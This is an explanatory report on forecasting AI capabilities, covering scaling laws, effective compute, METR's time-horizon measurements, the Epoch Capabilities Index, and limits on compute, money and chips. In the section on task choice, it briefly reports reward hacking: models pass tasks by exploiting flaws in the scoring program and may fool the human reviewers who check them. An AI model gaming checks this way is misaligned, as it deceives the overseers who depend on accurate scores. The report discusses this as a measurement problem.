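For Chinchilla, the sum is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before, and no amount of compute lowers it below 1.82. The models used to fit the formula had at most about 16 billion parameters, so the bottom three rows are extrapolations.

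Researchers are still revising the formula. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends it to repeated and synthetic text, counting each such token as some fraction of a fresh one. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues found that the formula errs by several percent when a model is very large or very small relative to its data. This happens because the formula adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, whereas in practice extra data helps more when the model is also larger. Raising the sum of the penalties to a fitted power cut the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

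At the compute of today's largest runs, the two versions give best ratios of data to model size that differ by a factor of a hundred. In practice, developers also often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models cost less to run.

Still, every revision has kept the finding that loss falls smoothly, with diminishing returns, as compute grows, and companies rely on it. Shortly after starting to train GPT-4, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

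### Better algorithms and effective compute

Developers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers count these gains since some base year as extra compute, and call the result effective compute. If a new method needs a third of the compute an old one did, each operation counts as three.

In its worked example, 80,000 Hours assumes that training compute grows fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Over five years, training compute grows by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024, and algorithmic efficiency by 3⁵, or 243. Together they increase effective compute by a factor of about 249,000. The increase would reach 300,000 after 5.1 years, which is spring 2028 if counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

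80,000 Hours picked 300,000 because it estimates that the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about that large. GPT-2, from 2019, could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. 80,000 Hours therefore forecasts that developers will be able to repeat that jump, at least in inputs, by about 2028.

The figure for compute looks about right. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and estimates that a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year. Recent spending is consistent with similar growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though much of this capacity serves customers instead of training models. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* extends the trend to training runs of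 about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, thousands of times GPT-4's compute. Whether there will be enough chips, power and money for this is discussed below.

The algorithmic rate is much less certain. The figure of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached the same figure from the falling prices of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

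Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports gains that are faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence and guessed that the gain is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, suggests a still higher figure. Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, benchmarks saturate before they can show a long trend, and one critic thought an estimate Ho had worked on might be up to nine times too high.

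A 25-fold disagreement about how fast algorithms improve moves the forecast date by only about three years. If compute grows 5-fold a year, the 300,000-fold gain takes 5.5 years with algorithms improving 2-fold a year, 4.7 years at 3-fold, 3.2 years at 10-fold and 2.3 years at 50-fold. Part of this difference cancels out, because faster algorithmic progress in the past would mean that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was bigger than 300,000-fold, and so would take longer to match.

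The more serious problem is that researchers aren't sure what they have been measuring. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10 times a year, efficiency would have grown a millionfold in that time, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better data. Developers now filter their text carefully and train models on text written by other models. They also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

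Ho's other explanation is that some inventions improve efficiency more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from using more compute with a few old ones.

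If so, multiplying 4 by 3 is misleading, because the two numbers aren't independent. A slowdown in compute would also slow the algorithmic gains, so progress would slow more than that calculation suggests. The evidence for this is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to a scale about 100,000 times larger. Models also improved a good deal in the year before Ho wrote, even though training compute grew little, and better data explains that improvement more easily.

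### What changed after 2024

Until 2024, forecasters could treat training compute as roughly the same as pretraining compute. That changed with reasoning models, which also rely on reinforcement learning. It used very little computing at first, so developers could increase it much faster than they could build data centres. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million worth of computing on reinforcement learning for R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, when the largest companies could afford a thousand times as much. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning grew from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to most of it in 2026.

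Epoch AI's *AI software progress* estimates that reasoning models improved performance on some benchmarks as much as the Transformer did. It also notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model. A forecast based on the size of the training run would have predicted that GPT-5 would be less capable than GPT-4.5.

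The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a rough idea of how much progress a forecast based on pretraining alone would have missed. The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Reasoning models can also use more compute after training, by thinking for longer before they answer. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4o, an improved GPT-4, could usefully think for about a minute, and o1 for the equivalent of an hour. When OpenAI let o1 think 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems kept rising. Epoch AI had estimated in 2023 that extra compute at run time could sometimes make up for using 100 times less compute in training.

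In an extreme case, OpenAI's models wrote more than 100 billion tokens on the way to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A person writing 300 tokens a minute would need over 600 years without a break to produce that many. A developer pays for pretraining once, but somebody has to pay for long thinking every time it is used. Long thinking therefore makes an ability available early to those with an important enough problem, and later to everyone else.

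Agent tools are the last of the four drivers that 80,000 Hours lists, after pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time. They take little computing to build, so a compute forecast barely accounts for them. Even people who worked with agents misjudged how soon they would become useful. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

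Forecasts from compute are not always too cautious, because reinforcement learning could grow from almost nothing to most of the budget only once. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued for this reason that the faster pace would probably end in 2026 or 2027. 80,000 Hours agrees that reinforcement learning can now grow only as fast as total training compute, but expects at least one new driver of progress by 2030, because researchers have found one every year or two and look for another when an old one weakens. That assumption is reasonable, though it rests on a handful of cases. Anyone who simply extends the pace of 2024 to 2026 is also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a new driver will appear.

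The shift also made progress more uneven, because the signal for reinforcement learning is weaker and more expensive to obtain in subjects without checkable answers, such as business strategy or writing. 80,000 Hours sees some carry-over from checkable subjects to others, such as o1's improvement at legal reasoning, but compute now predicts general ability less well than it did for GPT-4.

### From prediction error to particular abilities

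Researchers can't tell from a predicted loss of 1.89 whether a model can find a security flaw or run a laboratory. To forecast that, they need a second relationship, between loss or compute and success at a task.

In one narrow case, OpenAI accurately predicted a model's capability before it had finished training. It predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from models that had used as little as a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which followed a power law even while the success rate itself was low. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies much the same method to other benchmarks and finds that predictability depends partly on how many attempts the model gets at each problem.

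This method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval, the kind a forecaster of dangerous abilities would most like to know about. It also acknowledged that some abilities were hard to predict. On one task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that such surprises are common. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody can predict these abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. The score stays close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply.

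Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps are a "mirage" produced by the way researchers score the models. For example, a sum with a ten-digit answer may be marked right only if every digit is right. As a model's accuracy on each digit climbs from 50% to 70% to 90%, its share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The score appears to leap even though the underlying skill improves steadily. A measure that gives partial credit would have shown the improvement all along. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) contrasts this argument with later findings.

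But partial credit doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and others used two sets of exam questions to test models at many points during training. They scored the models by accuracy and by two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. All three measures began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold. Du and others proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

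Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this to the wrong answers. A model picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so its score depends on the probability of each wrong option as well as the right one. Forecasters therefore need to predict how all of these probabilities change with scale.

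The dispute is partly about the definition of "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether the word should cover an ability that looks sudden on a pass-or-fail measure but smooth on a finer one. The answer hardly matters for forecasting. People often care about the pass-or-fail measure, because a program that breaks into a computer, for example, either works or doesn't. A smoother measure gives warning only if somebody was already tracking it. Du's thresholds have the same drawback, because researchers find out where a threshold lies by watching models cross it.

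So forecasters can predict with some confidence that a model with a thousand times more effective compute will be better at nearly everything they already measure, but they are much less able to predict which new things it will do. For this reason, many now extend trends in measured ability directly instead of predicting the loss first. The next section covers the problems with this approach.

### Does scaling buy too little?

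The philosopher Toby Ord is more sceptical, and argues that the scaling laws show how poor the returns to compute are. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, times as much compute, which is about a million times as much.

The arithmetic is right, but halving the total loss is an odd target because most of a good model's loss comes from the unpredictability of text itself. No model can remove that part, and Kaplan's formula did not separate it out. With Besiroglu's corrected values, halving the part that a better model could remove still takes about 50 times the compute, and each halving lowers the loss by less than the one before.

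Another reply is that loss is the wrong measure, because small reductions in it can go with large differences in what a model can do. 80,000 Hours points instead to the direct relationship between compute and test results. In 2021, for instance, OpenAI increased the compute behind a coding model 100,000-fold, and the model solved steadily harder problems as it grew. This is a good reply, but it concedes to Ord that if every *tenfold* increase in compute brings a similar gain, each gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The remaining dispute is whether the gains are worth the expense, and customers who now spend around $100 billion a year on the leading models evidently think they are.

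Progress can also be fast despite poor returns if the inputs grow fast enough. At 12 times a year, effective compute grows a millionfold in about five and a half years. Better algorithms supply part of that growth without extra spending on chips, and reinforcement learning on top of pretraining has let developers improve some abilities with less compute than Kaplan's curve would suggest. Ord's argument therefore gives little reason to doubt the progress of the past few years. It is stronger for the years after growth in compute slows, when developers could no longer make up for poor returns by rapidly increasing compute.

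## What do measurements of AI ability show, and how far can they be extended?

Forecasting AI ability by extending a measured trend requires a scale that covers both weak and strong models. Single benchmarks saturate too quickly, so most such forecasts use a broader measure, either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time.

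### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes. This measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would.

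METR first times skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average and are paid to do each task as fast as they can. It usually gets about four attempts per task. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the results. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average (times of 1, 1 and 8 hours give 2 hours instead of 3.3). Each model attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

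The next step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes on the task. α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is where log₂ t = α/β. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter.

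The best models of September 2026 had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. A curve through 16 and 3 hours has a β of about 0.57 and predicts 91% success on one-hour tasks, but 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

A model can reliably complete some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

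### From seconds to hours

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and gave new estimates for 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release and predate a correction METR made in March. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

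| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

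On a logarithmic scale these points lie close to a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. How long a doubling takes depends on where the line starts:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
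| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row shows the "about 7 months" trend that made the chart famous, and the row below it shows the figure of about 4 months that many people now use. The bottom row is based on few models.

METR found that an exponential fitted the data available in March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, to the data because growth hasn't slowed yet and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. The good fit of an exponential so far is therefore no evidence against a ceiling.

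### Doubts about the human times

METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the others. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks, which are the ones that distinguish the newest models from each other.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.

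An error that makes every task look twice as long doesn't change the estimated doubling time, because it also doubles every model's horizon. An error that affects only long tasks would change it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, because METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks. In that case, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimates.

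Nguyen and Fithian also question whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. In METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and o1, which Lee puts at 40 minutes in December 2024, so the chart probably exaggerates their improvement over those two years. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the objection applies less to growth since o1. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

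### The choice of tasks, and cheating

When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and updated 53. These changes cut the estimated doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

METR considers the new set better, and the new doubling time is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept most of the old ones, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR accepts that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. A different but equally reasonable selection could easily have given a doubling time of 5 months instead of 4.

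Models also sometimes pass a task without doing the work by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR removed or changed some tasks that made this easy. It also searches each new model's runs for signs of cheating, using language models, keywords and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. These checks should catch crude cheating, but a cheat that fools the reviewers still counts as a success, and better models are presumably better at fooling them.

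### Tidy tests and untidy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically. Much real work isn't like this. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale up to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar pace on both the messier and the less messy ones.

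METR makes much the same point. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, because an employee who already knows the project would be faster. METR also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic check does, and code that passes its tests may still be too hard to maintain.

Since the autumn of 2026, the benchmark can be compared with data from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finished the company's researchers' tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a 50% horizon of very roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling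 about every five months. The models were far less capable on this work than on METR's tasks, but by this measure they improved almost as fast.

The results are worse at an 80% success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from the companies' data that AI reaches 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Both results can be true if agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail but remained unreliable on short ones. Such agents would be useful to a researcher who can check the output and try again, but less useful to anyone who wants to delegate the work without checking it.

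Naam says that horizons at 80% success are 33 to 41 times longer on the benchmark than in real work, but those benchmark horizons are projections from the ECI. The best models managed about three hours in September, roughly 11 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That is close to the tenfold gap that Naam says people already expected between a general programmer and a specialist. This comparison may understate the gap, because newer models would probably have had a longer horizon by October. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved, so the trend in its figures may not reflect improvement alone.

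Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

AI ability varies by task, even within one company's research. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. "A horizon of 16 hours" is therefore incomplete without "on software tasks", a qualifier that people who quote the chart often omit.

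### Why METR can no longer measure the best models

To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which is why its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian analysed a version of the chart that ended with Mythos.

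Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it's expensive. Four attempts at a task that takes an expert a working month (167 hours) would take 668 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled work in another study, timing the task would cost about $100,000. Some attempts would probably fail, and METR needs dozens of tasks.

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that they added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement.

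In one of the open-ended tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models are improving at this second task, though. The staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Judgments like these are more relevant to real research than a pass mark from a scoring program, but they are much harder to turn into a trend line, and Matt Putz of METR expects this to remain difficult.

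METR has also tried measuring cost instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress. Strong models can't saturate this measure because it has no pass mark, but METR has so far tried it on only one problem, and the estimate of what people spend is very uncertain.

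### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI avoids the need to time anyone. Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks, by the count in Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets an ability θ. Each benchmark gets a difficulty b and a slope a, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score is

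1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores together.

This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test. If one group of models took an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another group took the medium one and a hard one, the medium benchmark links the two groups. When models saturate a benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one without starting a new scale.

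The scale arbitrarily assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025, and every other score is relative to those two. In November 2026 Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, 5 points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score a week later. The best models are therefore about 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after about the same length of time.

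Some companies keep their own versions of the index. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while Epoch estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. Anthropic's has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a METR investigation reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI itself, a claim examined in a later section. Naam thinks Anthropic was largely catching up with its rivals.

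Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all statements of this kind. Saying that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale with equal steps, such as degrees Celsius, and no measure of AI ability has equal steps. A benchmark can support the claim that one model is better than another, but not that one improvement is twice as large as another. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, the step from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters more than all the later ones.

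Lewis is right about the ECI, whose points mean nothing outside the index, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that time horizons have the same problem. But the objection matters less for a forecast with a concrete target. A prediction that a model will complete month-long software tasks by 2030 can be right or wrong even if the steps along the way are unequal.

### Has progress accelerated?

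Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines whether AI progress has sped up, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming problems.

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight candidate curves. The simplest was a single straight line, meaning steady progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and others. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit any past data, so the researchers judged the candidates by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. They fitted each curve to data from the early AI models only, measured its error over the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process.

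On three of the four measures, the single straight line did worse than curves that allow for acceleration. Overall, the two separate lines predicted best on these three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single line fitted best. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

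The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch doesn't claim that other abilities accelerated too. It also couldn't settle on one growth rate, because several of the accelerating curves predicted about equally well. Forecasts from those curves are similar six months ahead but very different five years ahead, so the study is good evidence of an acceleration in 2024 but a poor basis for forecasting abilities in 2031.

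### Extending the trend to a month of work

Suppose the 80% horizon was 3 hours in September 2026. To reach a working month, or 167 hours, it would have to grow about 56-fold, which is log₂(167/3) ≈ 5.8 doublings. If it doubles every 4 months, this would take 23 months, until August 2028. Doubling every 7 months, it would take 41 months, until early 2030, and doubling every 12 months, it would take 70 months, until the middle of 2032.

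The starting point matters as well. This table repeats the sum for a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and for Naam's estimate of 16 minutes on real work at OpenAI:

| Starting point in autumn 2026 | Doublings needed | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success, test tasks) | 3.4 | Late 2027 | September 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 3 hours (80% success, test tasks) | 5.8 | August 2028 | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
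| 16 minutes (80% success, real work) | 9.3 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Early 2036 |

The dates span more than eight years, and all assume steady exponential growth. The choice of doubling time, success rate (50% or 80%) and type of task (test or real) affects them far more than errors in the human times do. An error of a factor of 2.3 in those times equals 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by 5 months on the fastest trend and 14 months on the slowest.

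The 4-month rate assumes that the pace since 2023 continues. The ECI gives a similar figure. Naam notes that each doubling of the 80% horizon has come with a rise of about five ECI points, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models. The rule also overshot for Mythos Preview. Before METR had tested the model, Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to predict an 80% horizon of around 6 hours, but Naam reads about 4 hours off METR's chart.

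The 7-month doubling time is the average since 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown that would bring horizons back to that rate, but the ECI shows no slowdown so far, and Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend. A 12-month doubling time would be slower than any METR has measured over these periods, but it is plausible. Models without reasoning training gained about 6 ECI points a year, which by Naam's rule means a doubling every 10 months, and growth in computing could slow.

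Progress could also be faster than any of these rates. Todd describes a common argument that the horizon should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. On this view, each doubling is easier than the last. A commenter on Todd's post replied that people don't develop this way, and that being able to deliver a large feature in a few weeks with little supervision doesn't make a junior programmer ready to plan and lead a million-line project.

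## Can computing, data and money keep growing into the 2030s?

The forecasts so far assume that AI developers' use of money, chips, electricity, training data and researchers can keep growing at roughly recent rates. Each of these has a limit, and the supply of chips will probably be the first hard limit, around 2028 or 2029.

| Input | Recent growth | Nearest limit | When it may bind |
|---|---|---|---|
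| Spending | 84% a year at four large technology companies | Cash flow and investors' patience | 2027 at the earliest |
| Chips | New computing capacity, 2.5-fold a year | Machines for making advanced chips | 2028–2029 |
| Electricity | Power of the largest site, 2.3-fold a year | Power plants and grid connections | After 2028 |
| Training text | 2.2-fold a year, if it keeps pace with compute | Stock of public human writing | 2027 or later |
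| Researchers | OpenAI's staff, about 80% a year from 2021 to 2025 | Pool of talented people | Early 2030s |

### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

Epoch AI projects training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Such a run would need a cluster of chips that costs over $100 billion and draws gigawatts of power. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to complete it.

The largest training run of known size is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company may already have done a larger run without disclosing it. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be 200 times larger than Grok 4's. Training compute would reach that level in late 2028 if it grew 5-fold a year, and in spring 2030 if it grew 3-fold.

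The hardware also looks attainable. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that 100 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, could carry out a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 11 million. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If the size of the largest data centre keeps growing at that pace, a single site will be large enough by about mid-2029. Developers can also split a run between sites.

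Even a cost of $100 billion is no longer extraordinary. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, $100 billion buys two gigawatts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta each planned to invest more than $100 billion in 2026, though not all of it in AI.

### Spending

Those four companies together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to invest $720–740 billion over the full year.

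Most of them cannot pay for this out of current income. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026) reports that the same four companies and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations covered its spending. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) gives a Bank of America forecast that the largest data-centre builders could invest up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available. That would be growth of roughly 40–60%, depending on which companies the bank counts, so even this forecast implies a slowdown.

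Investors are getting nervous about AI spending. Their fears helped wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). In a November survey cited by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. The companies buying AI seem more confident. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies intended to cut their AI budget.

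Analysts disagree about whether money is already the main constraint. The Information argues that it is, because meeting projected demand for data centres in 2030 could cost nearly $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Microsoft's experience also suggests that supply was the tighter limit in late 2026. It cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late.

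### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Yet the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 5-fold a year. Developers have managed this partly by training for longer and partly by getting a larger share of the world's chips, and they can't do either indefinitely.

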